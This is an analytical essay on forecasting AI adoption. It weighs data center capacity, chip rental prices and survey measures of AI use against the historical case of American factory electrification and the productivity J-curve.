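Company results support the claim that capacity is scarce. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud, although some of Google's growth came from selling its own chips. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73 percent more than a year earlier. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, whose forecast MacCarthy cites, expects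 builders to add 51 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027 against demand for 56, and 68 gigawatts in 2028 against demand for 86. If that forecast is right, the glut MacCarthy predicts would have to come after 2028.

Rental prices are a useful check on this view, because people who rent chips have no reason to overpay. In mid-October an index of actual rentals put Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53 in a preliminary sample of 36 listings. Chip rents then rose in November. Chips are cheap to run, so owners with many idle ones would have cut their prices steeply. They haven't, which is good evidence that few chips are idle.

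This evidence has two gaps. Cloud companies report the capacity they have sold, which can exceed use because customers may leave some reserved chips idle. And computers in heavy use do not always earn enough to cover their cost. Customers' paid use of large AI models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), rose 79 percent from October to November 2026, but the average price fell 39 percent and spending grew only 8 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The average price may have fallen because customers moved to cheaper models, and one month could be an exception. Still, if prices kept falling that fast, AI could spread widely while the companies that built the data centers lost money.

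### Telling a glut from a shortage

Construction rises in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Rents can show the difference sooner. Long-distance fiber lease prices fell by an average of 70 percent in two years, and the same fall would take H100 rents from $2.74 to about 82 cents an hour. Old chips also lose value when better ones arrive, so a fall in rents for the newest chips would be a clearer warning.

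If OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for their computing with revenue from businesses and households, their demand for it would no longer depend on investors' willingness to keep funding them. Surveys of AI use overstate how deeply firms rely on it, so they cannot show whether that revenue would be enough.

Railway revenue per mile would have given an early warning, since it fell 17 percent between 1845 and 1847 while spending was still climbing to its peak. The nearest equivalent for AI is revenue per dollar of equipment. In the quarter to June 2026, Azure revenue was 43 percent higher than a year earlier, but the cost of Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software had risen 63 percent, so Azure earned about 12 percent less per dollar of equipment. This does not necessarily mean demand was weak, because some of the machines had only just arrived, others run Microsoft's own products,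 and higher chip prices would raise the cost without adding capacity. Azure's growth rose to 48 percent in the next quarter, and Microsoft forecast 49 to 50 percent for the one after. If customers are buying the new capacity, revenue per dollar of equipment should stop falling as the machines come into use.

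## The view that wide use waits for rebuilt workplaces: the electrification of factories

Chip rents and revenue per dollar of equipment can show whether customers are paying for new data centers, but not whether those customers have changed how they work. Some forecasters think wide use of AI must wait for that change, and their main evidence is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

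The economic historian Paul David made this case in a short 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). Computers were spreading at the time while productivity grew slowly, and David thought electricity had gone through a similar stage. According to History News Network, electricity had brought few gains in business efficiency by 1900, about two decades after the first generating stations opened.

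### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) is the main source for the engineering history and draws on trade journals and the debates of engineering societies. In most factories before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel powered all the machines. It turned a metal shaft, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts passed the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, and other belts carried it through holes in the ceiling to the floors above.

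In this arrangement, which engineers called line-shaft drive, the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them used up between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, whatever order the work required, and owners built factories several floors high so that no machine was far from the engine.

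Factory owners at first used electric motors only to replace the engine. In 1895 a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but its shafts, belts and rows of looms stayed as they were.

During the 1890s some factory owners adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one department. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors for about 40 shops, so managers could shut down one shop while the others kept running. Group drive also let departments face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

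Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but this was a weak reason to convert because fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product. Even the largest saving lowered that cost by less than 1 percent.

In the last arrangement, unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load, while a group motor had to meet only the average load, because its machines rarely all worked hard at once. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. It saved energy and maintenance, but Devine concludes that it probably cost only slightly less overall than group drive.

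### What the shafts had prevented

The main benefit of unit drive was that owners could put machines anywhere. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that a part moved straight from one operation to the next instead of traveling back and forth across the building. With no shafts or belts overhead, electric cranes could lift heavy work in and out of machines anywhere in the plant. Workers could also take portable power tools to large workpieces that were hard to move.

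The building could change too. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so they could be lighter and have skylights. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that unit drive made long, single-story factories practical, with walls that needed no bracing to support shafts. Owners could extend these factories without rehanging shafts or stopping production.

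In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The reports came from early adopters, who probably had more to gain than most, so the typical benefit was likely smaller. Even a benefit several times smaller would have far exceeded the saving on fuel. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works told engineers that the company would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

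### Why old factories waited

David and Wright argue that owners didn't rebuild at once, despite the large gains, mainly because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. In an invented example, a steam factory costs $50,000 a year to run. A new electric factory could make the same goods for $42,000 a year, but would cost $100,000 to build, which at 10 percent interest adds $10,000 a year. The owner of the steam factory keeps it, because $50,000 is less than $52,000. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way. A new steam factory that cost $90,000 to build would come to $59,000 a year with running costs and interest, so the newcomer chooses electricity.

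The cost of converting an existing plant also made unit drive look worse than it was. David and Wright cite a 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills, which found that equipment for unit drive cost 10 to 27 percent more than equipment for group drive. That comparison left out the savings from designing a cheaper building around unit drive, which were available only to owners building a new factory.

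Owners who wanted to convert faced other obstacles. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for individual motors. Electricity was also hard to buy in large amounts. In 1909 manufacturers still generated 64 percent of the power for their motors on site. By 1919 they bought 57 percent from utilities, whose larger stations and steam turbines had made electricity cheaper.

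Owners also had to learn what to do with the motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and designing and installing the systems for free, much as Microsoft now sends engineers to help customers build AI systems. Utilities had more success with firms building new plants than with those that already had their own generators. Some old plants never gave up their shafts, and one shoe factory in Maine was still turning them with electric motors in 1962.

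### The order of events

Devine's figures put the spread of motors alongside productivity. The productivity columns use an index in which 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Motors' share of power driving factory machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The census figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* give two of the missing shares, about 12 percent in 1904 and just under 39 percent in 1914. Motors therefore spread steadily for 20 years, while output per hour rose by only 28 percent in total. It rose by 72 percent in the next ten years. Factories made 64 percent more goods in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 percent fewer hours of work and only 8 percent more capital.

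The surge was also broad. David and Wright report that manufacturing productivity (output relative to all inputs) grew less than 1 percent a year for three decades, then more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, and that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. So a few fast-growing industries, such as cars, can't explain the surge.

An observer hoping to predict this surge could have watched several developments.

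| Development | Early examples | When it became common |
|---|---|---|
| Central power stations | 1882 | Utilities had more generating capacity than all factories combined after about 1914 |
| Electric motors in factories | 1883 | A quarter of drive power in 1909, over half in 1919 |
| Factories laid out for group drive | Mid-1890s | Through World War I |
| Machine tools designed for their own motors | About 1904 | After World War I |
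| Factories with a motor on each machine | Before 1900 | 1920s |
| Rapid productivity growth | None in the national figures | 1919–1929 |

The first power stations were a sign that productivity might surge, but they opened 37 years before it did, too early to indicate when. The growth of utilities was a better signal. Their generating capacity passed that of factories about five years before the surge, and their cheap power let small firms electrify without buying a generator.

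The share of factory power that came from electric motors was a misleading indicator of productivity. It reached 25 percent in 1909, but a matching rise in productivity took another decade. The share included both motors that turned old shafts and motors mounted on machines, and only the second kind allowed owners to rearrange their factories.

A different calculation with the same data would have separated them. Unit drive needed much more motor capacity, so the ratio of total horsepower to capital should rise as unit drive spreads. That ratio changed little from 1889 to 1909, fell slightly by 1919 and then rose 36 percent by 1929. The ratio would have been good evidence that owners were adopting unit drive, but it turned at about the same time as productivity, so it is a coincident indicator.

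The most useful series would have been the number of factories, particularly new ones, using unit drive, but nobody collected it. Devine had to infer when unit drive became common from engineers' arguments, machine tool design and the growth of utilities. Even with good data, a forecaster would have had only one episode to learn from, and World War I interrupted it. David and Wright suspect that the war delayed new factories in the US and made the later surge sharper.

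### How long the delay was

The usual account of electrification puts about 40 years between the first power stations and the productivity gains. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, challenge the idea that the gains were slow. They used data on industries in each US county from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that had used a lot of energy before electrification with those that had used little, at different distances from early hydroelectric plants. If electricity raised productivity, energy-intensive industries near those plants should have gained the most.

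They found that output per worker rose quickly and stayed higher. Companies soon added capital and reorganized their work, so the findings still support the idea that reorganization mattered. Productivity rose without any increase in jobs in places where an industry's firms were large to begin with, while both output and employment grew where firms were small.

If factories gained soon after cheap electricity reached them, the national gains may have been slow largely because utilities took time to supply it. But the places near hydroelectric plants were unusual, and energy-intensive industries probably had the most to gain from better power, so the typical factory may have responded more slowly.

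British experience also suggests that electricity supply mattered. Britain began with many small local power companies, and Parliament did not create a central board to organize the system until 1926. Most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933, and manufacturing productivity grew faster from 1929 to 1937 than from 1924 to 1929. A country that starts late can copy methods that others have already worked out, and by the end of the 1930s, according to David and Wright, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones.

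Japan moved even faster. By 1930 its shift to electric power was more complete than that of the US, partly because many of its small workshops had never had steam engines to replace. Many weaving shops went directly from hand looms to electric ones.

Forecasts for AI based on this history therefore depend heavily on the starting date. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 is like the first power station in 1882, the comparison implies a wait of decades. If companies can already buy capable AI cheaply, as American factories could buy power by about 1917, the main effects may be only a few years away. The history of electrification doesn't show which date is the right match.

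Rising wages also encouraged factories to switch to electricity. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year were moving to the US. The war and then new laws stopped most of this immigration, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. In the example of the steam factory, suppose wages make up $30,000 of the old factory's yearly running costs and $24,000 of the new one's. If wages rise by half, the old factory costs $65,000 a year to run, while the new one costs $64,000 including interest. The owner now has a reason to rebuild, although electricity is no better than before.

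David and Wright think this coincidence made the American surge exceptional. Manufacturing productivity grew 5.3 percent a year in the US during the 1920s, compared with about 4.3 percent in Japan and 1.9 percent in Britain from 1924 to 1937. They point to American employers' experience with high wages and to a growing supply of workers with high school educations, who could learn a series of new routines. The same technology can therefore produce quite different gains, so even an accurate forecast of its spread leaves the size of its effect uncertain.

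### Adoption lags for other technologies

Economists have measured the spread of many technologies besides electricity. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with large differences between technologies and countries. A later paper, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extends their method to 31 technologies and puts the average at 41 years. Both papers find that newer technologies have spread faster.

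In this research, an adoption lag is the time a technology takes to arrive in a country. It doesn't measure how much people then use the technology, so these averages don't estimate how long AI will take to change an economy, although people sometimes use them that way. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates arrival from use by fitting the same basic curve to each country's use of a technology and letting the curve shift. A shift to the right means the technology arrived later, and a shift down means the country uses it less intensively.

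The second shift, in how intensively a technology is used, can be large. *How do new technologies diffuse* finds that developing economies on average use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones. AI has already arrived almost everywhere with an internet connection, so its adoption lag by this definition is very short, but we don't yet know how intensively people will use it. Electric motors also arrived in American factories before they were fully used. By 1919 motors supplied over half of the factories' drive power, but few factories had reorganized around one motor per machine.

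Adoption lags have been falling, which is evidence that AI will not simply repeat electrification's timetable. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of technologies developed since 1925 converged three times as fast as their use of older ones. This result compares countries, so it does not show that companies within a country reorganize three times as fast.

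### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing takes time and money, and official statistics measure much of that spending poorly. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and later rises above its starting level.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, for a total of $10 million. It assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around a new technology for two years. The other 90 produce $9 million a year. The company still employs 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But the 10 workers are producing a better way of working, which national accounts generally don't record as output. If statisticians counted it as $1 million of output a year, measured productivity would not fall.

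After two years, all 100 workers return to production and the new methods raise their output by 15 percent, to $11.5 million. The statistics now overstate the gain in efficiency because they include the whole increase, although part of it is the return on the $2 million that the company invested in redesign. At a 10 percent return, that part would be $200,000, or 2 of the 15 percentage points.

*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a Faster, Please! article on David's work, makes the same point about learning and investment that don't raise output at first. David and Wright list several other causes economists have proposed for an early slowdown, including skills and machines losing value sooner and the risk of adopting a technology before it is reliable.

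Factories in the early 20th century seem to partly fit this view. Their output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then rose by about half in a decade. Some owners had added electric motors to factories that were already equipped, which increased their capital without much change in how the factories worked. But this ratio had been falling since at least 1879, before any factory had an electric motor, so electrification can explain only part of the decline.

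The J-curve makes disappointing productivity figures hard for a forecaster to interpret. They could mean that companies are investing in changes that will pay off later, or that the technology doesn't help them much. Evidence on the investment itself, such as how many employees companies assign to redesigning work, would help tell these apart. So would comparing companies that reorganized early with similar ones that did not. If the early companies still have no advantage after several years, the J-curve becomes a poor explanation for the disappointing figures.

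### Computers and the critics of the comparison

David used electricity to argue that it was too early to give up on computers. US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, which fits that argument, but the boom faded after the early 2000s. By contrast, the era of high growth that began in the 1920s lasted into the 1970s, according to David and Wright.

Some skeptics said that electrification and computerization had little in common. They argued, among other things, that computers had improved much faster than electric power, so the slow spread of motors was no guide. David defended the comparison with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. He and Wright report that comparing the falling prices of computing and electricity answers the objection about speed. They also calculate that computers' share of the services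 from business equipment grew at almost exactly the same rate as the use of smaller electric motors did between 1899 and 1914.

David and Wright nevertheless warn against making too much of such matches, which may be coincidences. They think the history can show that it was too soon to be disappointed, but not that a productivity surge must follow or when it would come. The path depends on private decisions and government policies that nobody has yet made.

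Their account of the personal computer is more useful than the matching curves. In the 1970s many companies used dedicated word processors, machines designed for one office task. Personal computers replaced them in the 1980s because they were more flexible. Companies often used the new computers as terminals for their existing mainframes, much as factory owners had connected motors to old shafts. Employees produced better-looking documents and more reports, but most organizations did not change how they divided work between departments.

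David and Wright expected bigger gains when companies built computing into specific tasks and connected their systems for orders, invoices and shipments. Managers tended to start with the changes that required the least reorganization, and David and Wright did not call this foolish. Many of those changes, such as a telephone line that took airline bookings all night, improved service in ways that productivity statistics did not measure.

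### The same argument about AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known modern form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Rapid improvement in AI models may therefore do little to speed up adoption.

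Their argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers who had come to agree with them because one new model was disappointing had probably misunderstood their view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes.

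Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but a company must still test them in clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat those trials as a permanent limit, and ask whether regulators could make testing faster and more efficient without losing its benefits. A forecaster who takes their view should track rules and institutions as well as buildings, because a change in either could remove a bottleneck.

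Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were installing it. The dynamo had a longer effect because it led to other innovations, including new factory designs. The microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They expect it to raise productivity, but note that major technologies have historically taken a long time to integrate into the economy.

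Baily and colleagues also describe a divide like the one between new and old factories. Internet companies such as Amazon and Google were using machine learning, an earlier form of AI, at large scale around 2010, but other companies began to adopt it in significant numbers only in 2018. The internet companies already ran on data and software, so they had less to reorganize. Hospitals illustrate the difficulty of adapting existing work. In a study that Baily and colleagues cite, radiologists who worked with an AI diagnostic tool got disappointing results because they struggled to judge how far to trust it.

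Software development is a more recent test. Narayanan wrote in 2026 that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and teams, yet they still needed engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster. On this account, AI can do any task that people can specify clearly, and people still do the work between those tasks, such as deciding what to build. But the change took about a year, and even a moderate gain in that time would be faster than most factories managed with electricity. The example therefore supports the claim about bottlenecks better than the claim that change takes decades.

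People who expect a much faster transformation reject the comparison with electricity. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarizes their view that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, produce systems far more capable than any person, and change the world shortly afterward instead of over decades.

How long wide use of AI must wait for rebuilt workplaces depends mainly on whether AI can do the reorganizing. Electric motors could not design factories, train workers or write manuals, so owners had to wait for engineers who understood the new layouts. An AI system can write the software that connects two departments, draft new procedures and teach employees to follow them. If it does this well, the know-how that was scarce in 1900 could become plentiful. Baily and colleagues' comparison with the microscope supports this possibility, because a technology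 that speeds up research can also speed up the inventions that make it useful.

Other causes of delay would remain. AI cannot make a factory owner write off equipment that still works, and patients in clinical trials would still take as long to respond to treatment. Managers who are legally responsible for a decision may want a person to check it even if the AI is usually right. The comparison with electricity is probably strongest in industries with expensive equipment or strict safety rules, and weakest for new companies whose work already happens on computers.

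This division makes it harder to use buildings as a signal. When a factory adopted unit drive, the change was visible from the street, because a long single-story plant replaced a tall one. Warehouses that convert to robots leave similar traces. But an insurance company can merge its claims and payments departments, let AI handle routine cases and change every employee's job without applying for a building permit. If most of the reorganization happens in offices, little of it may appear in construction records, even if it determines AI's effect.

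The history of factory electrification suggests asking companies directly whether they have changed who does which work because of AI. In the 1910s, asking factory owners whether each machine had its own motor would have been far more informative than asking whether they used electricity. Answers from companies founded in the past few years would be especially useful, since these companies have no old arrangements to protect and, like the builders of new factories, are likely to change first.

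## The view that AI spreads through equipment people already have

Some forecasters expect AI to spread widely with almost no visible change in the places where people live and work, because using it takes a screen and an internet connection, which most people in rich countries had before ChatGPT existed. A person can open a chatbot on a phone, and a company can add AI to office software it already rents, without a building permit. Factory owners who adopted electric motors, by contrast, had to buy, wire and install them.

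People who hold this view know that AI companies are building enormous data centers. They doubt that the size of those sites is a good guide to how many people use AI or how much work it does for them, partly because better methods let the same computers do more each year.

### How quickly people took up AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made the best-known comparison of AI with earlier technologies. According to The Decoder, they surveyed 5,014 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 about generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) report that 39.4 percent used it, compared with 20 percent for the internet after two years and for personal computers after three.

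| Technology | Starting point | What the figure measures | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | First power stations, 1882 | Motors' share of power driving machines | 25% after 27 years |
| Personal computer | IBM's PC, 1981 | Adults who used one | 20% after 3 years |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | Adults who used it | 20% after 2 years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Adults aged 18–64 who used it | 39.4% after 21 months |

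The electricity figure measures horsepower instead of people, so it gives only a rough sense of scale. The other three are more comparable, though they depend on the starting dates. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in mid-2020, and counting from then, generative AI took about four years to reach 39.4 percent. That is still faster than personal computers or the internet, which took more than five years to reach the same level.

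Much of this speed probably comes from people already having the equipment. IBM's first PC cost more than $1,500, while anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. AI's spread did depend on construction, but companies had done most of it years earlier, when they built phone networks and laid cable, probably including some of the fiber that bankrupted its owners around 2000.

### Who counts as a user

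Surveys taken at about the same time give very different estimates of AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI, while about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

Both figures can be right. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts a firm with five employees the same as one with 50,000, and small firms use AI less. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that weighting firms by employment raises the share using AI from 18 to 32 percent. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that workers also use AI for writing or research when their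 employers have not adopted it.

The Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use in November 2025. It had asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and it now asks whether they use it in any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). A forecaster who joined the old figures to the new ones would see a jump in adoption that came partly from the change in wording.

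The same survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have become fairly accurate. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to use it, and just over 21 percent did in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14 percent. Six months is a short lead time, since a large data center takes a year or more to build. But the survey measures expected AI use directly, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess how data center construction will lead to use.

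Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. In 2023, 21 percent used it at least occasionally (Fortune, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent used it at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counts only workers who use AI for work at least once a month.

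Surveys of the whole adult population disagree more. In February 2026, 49 percent of US adults said they used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that Edison Research found 52 percent had used AI in the past week that same month, and 65 percent by May. Weekly users should be fewer than all users, so the two firms must be measuring different things or reaching different people. Pew asked about chatbots, while Edison Research asked about AI platforms. Edison Research (2026) surveyed only about 1,000 people each time, but sampling error alone can't explain a 13-point rise. Gallup's figure for workers, however, rose by only 3 points between the first and third quarters.

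| Survey | Respondents | What counts as use | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms, every two weeks | Any business function, last two weeks | A quarter of firms, reported December 2026 |
| Gallup | About 23,000 employees, quarterly, online | At work, a few times a year or more | 53%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Workers aged 18–64, quarterly, online | Generative AI for the job | 45.2%, May 2026 |
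| Lazer and colleagues | 38,375 adults, including non-workers | For work, at least monthly | 45% of workers, summer 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults | Chatbots, for any purpose | 49%, February 2026 |
| Edison Research | About 1,000 adults | Any AI platform, past week | 65%, May 2026 |

Companies' own counts are larger and harder to check. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that researchers working with the company have counted logins for people with accounts and browser cookies for people without them. Someone who has two accounts, or who visits from a phone and a laptop without signing in, can therefore be counted twice. OpenAI has not made clear whether it still counts this way, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the number of distinct people.

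An outside estimate supports the general scale. In June 2026 the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app had one billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The two companies' totals can't be added together, because many people use both products and a monthly count includes people whom a weekly count leaves out.

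ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion monthly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The gap would be wider if both counts were weekly. But Facebook started in 2004, when far fewer people were online, and had to grow along with the internet.

### Light and heavy use

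Bick, Blandin and Deming still survey employed people, asking "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The question sets no minimum, so someone who uses a chatbot to write one email a month can answer yes. Their other questions give a better idea of how much people rely on AI. In May 2026, people used generative AI for only 6.3 percent of all work hours. It saved them time equal to 2.2 percent of all work hours, or about 21 minutes for each hour of use.

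Those savings rose from 1.6 percent of work hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2 percent a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. If workers had turned every saved minute into extra output, that increase would have added about half a percentage point to the year's productivity growth. By comparison, productivity in American factories grew more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. The half-point figure is probably too high, since workers estimate their own savings and may spend some of the saved time on other things.

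Lazer and colleagues found that 9 percent of workers save eight or more hours a week with AI and account for more than half of all the hours saved. Another 24 percent save between one and eight hours. If more workers start saving eight or more hours, AI's effect on the economy can therefore grow even while the share of people who use it stays flat.

Most workers' jobs have changed only a little. Kemp reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that AI mainly helps with individual tasks and has less effect on how whole workplaces operate. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

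People who expect transformation to wait for reorganized workplaces can point to this evidence. AI has reached half of American workers much as electric motors reached half of factory power by 1919, before most owners had rearranged their factories. Soto and colleagues compared productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity seemed to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the differences had been about the same for years, so AI may not be the cause. Easy access speeds up the first use of AI much more than it speeds up the reorganization of work.

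### Less computing for the same work

The case against using megawatts to measure AI's spread is stronger. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model. They combined 38 tests into one capability score, and modeled the score as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of operations in its training, *k* is the benefit of extra computing and *b* is the quality of the methods. Within a family of models that share the same methods, *b* stays fixed, so the differences between large and small models reveal *k*. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year.

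A developer who wants only last year's capability can therefore cut log *F* by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means using about one sixth of the computing. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no saving to a fiftyfold one, mainly because *k* is estimated from 12 models. The newest Llama family alone implies a twentyfold saving, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders usually overestimate how much computing goes into training Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that the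 largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only most models.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small relative to the capacity of the sites now under construction. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. A site with a gigawatt of IT power could run about 700,000 of them, which would finish the training run in about four days at 40 percent of peak speed. Total megawatts are therefore a poor guide to which company has the best model.

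Kaplan (2026) also argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a common measure of progress, misses part of what makes models better. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further by rewarding good answers. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The later training also needs computing power, but an observer who assumed that better models require much larger pretraining runs would have missed the improvement.

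Ho and colleagues measured savings in training, but most customers care about what it costs to get an answer. A model that took less computing to train can take more to run, as happened when developers taught models to reason at length before answering. Some new methods also give large gains only at large scale, so a company would need a large site to get the full benefit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so companies may use whatever computing they save to run more experiments.

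### More computing for each user

While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an AI agent works through a task in many steps, reading files, running programs and checking results, sometimes for hours. An agent can use far more computing than a person who asks a few questions a day, so a company may need new data centers even if it gains no users.

Suppose a company has 100 megawatts of computers serving 10 million chatbot users. Over a year it doubles its power, and better methods cut the computing for each answer by two thirds, so it can serve 60 million people. But if 2 million of them start using agents, and each then needs 25 times as much computing as a chatbot user, they take up as much capacity as 50 million chatbot users. That leaves room for 10 million chatbot users, so the same 200 megawatts could serve 60 million people or 12 million, depending on how they use it.

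Some evidence suggests that heavier use is now filling data centers. Customers' paid use of large models jumped 79 percent in November, far faster than the number of users grew in any survey, though that figure covers only one month. GitHub Copilot's switch in June to charging by usage also makes sense if some customers cost much more to serve than others.

The claim that construction has little to do with use is weaker if a few million people running agents account for most of the computing. In that case, megawatts may track their work better than a survey that counts everyone equally. Light use can spread without much construction, but heavy use probably can't as long as computing is scarce. Efficiency could change that, but only if it improves faster than people find new work for agents.

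### Capacity and adoption since 2023

Nobody publishes a complete count of the world's AI computing, so a comparison has to rely on substitutes.

| Measure | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest builders | About 70% a year since 2023 | About 5 times in three years |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 100 million in 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026 | 12 times |
| US employees using AI at work | 21% in 2023 to 53% in the third quarter of 2026 | 2.5 times |

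The 2023 figure for ChatGPT comes from Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). Soto and colleagues show that the cost of a given amount of chip performance has fallen steeply, so computing capacity has probably grown faster than spending.

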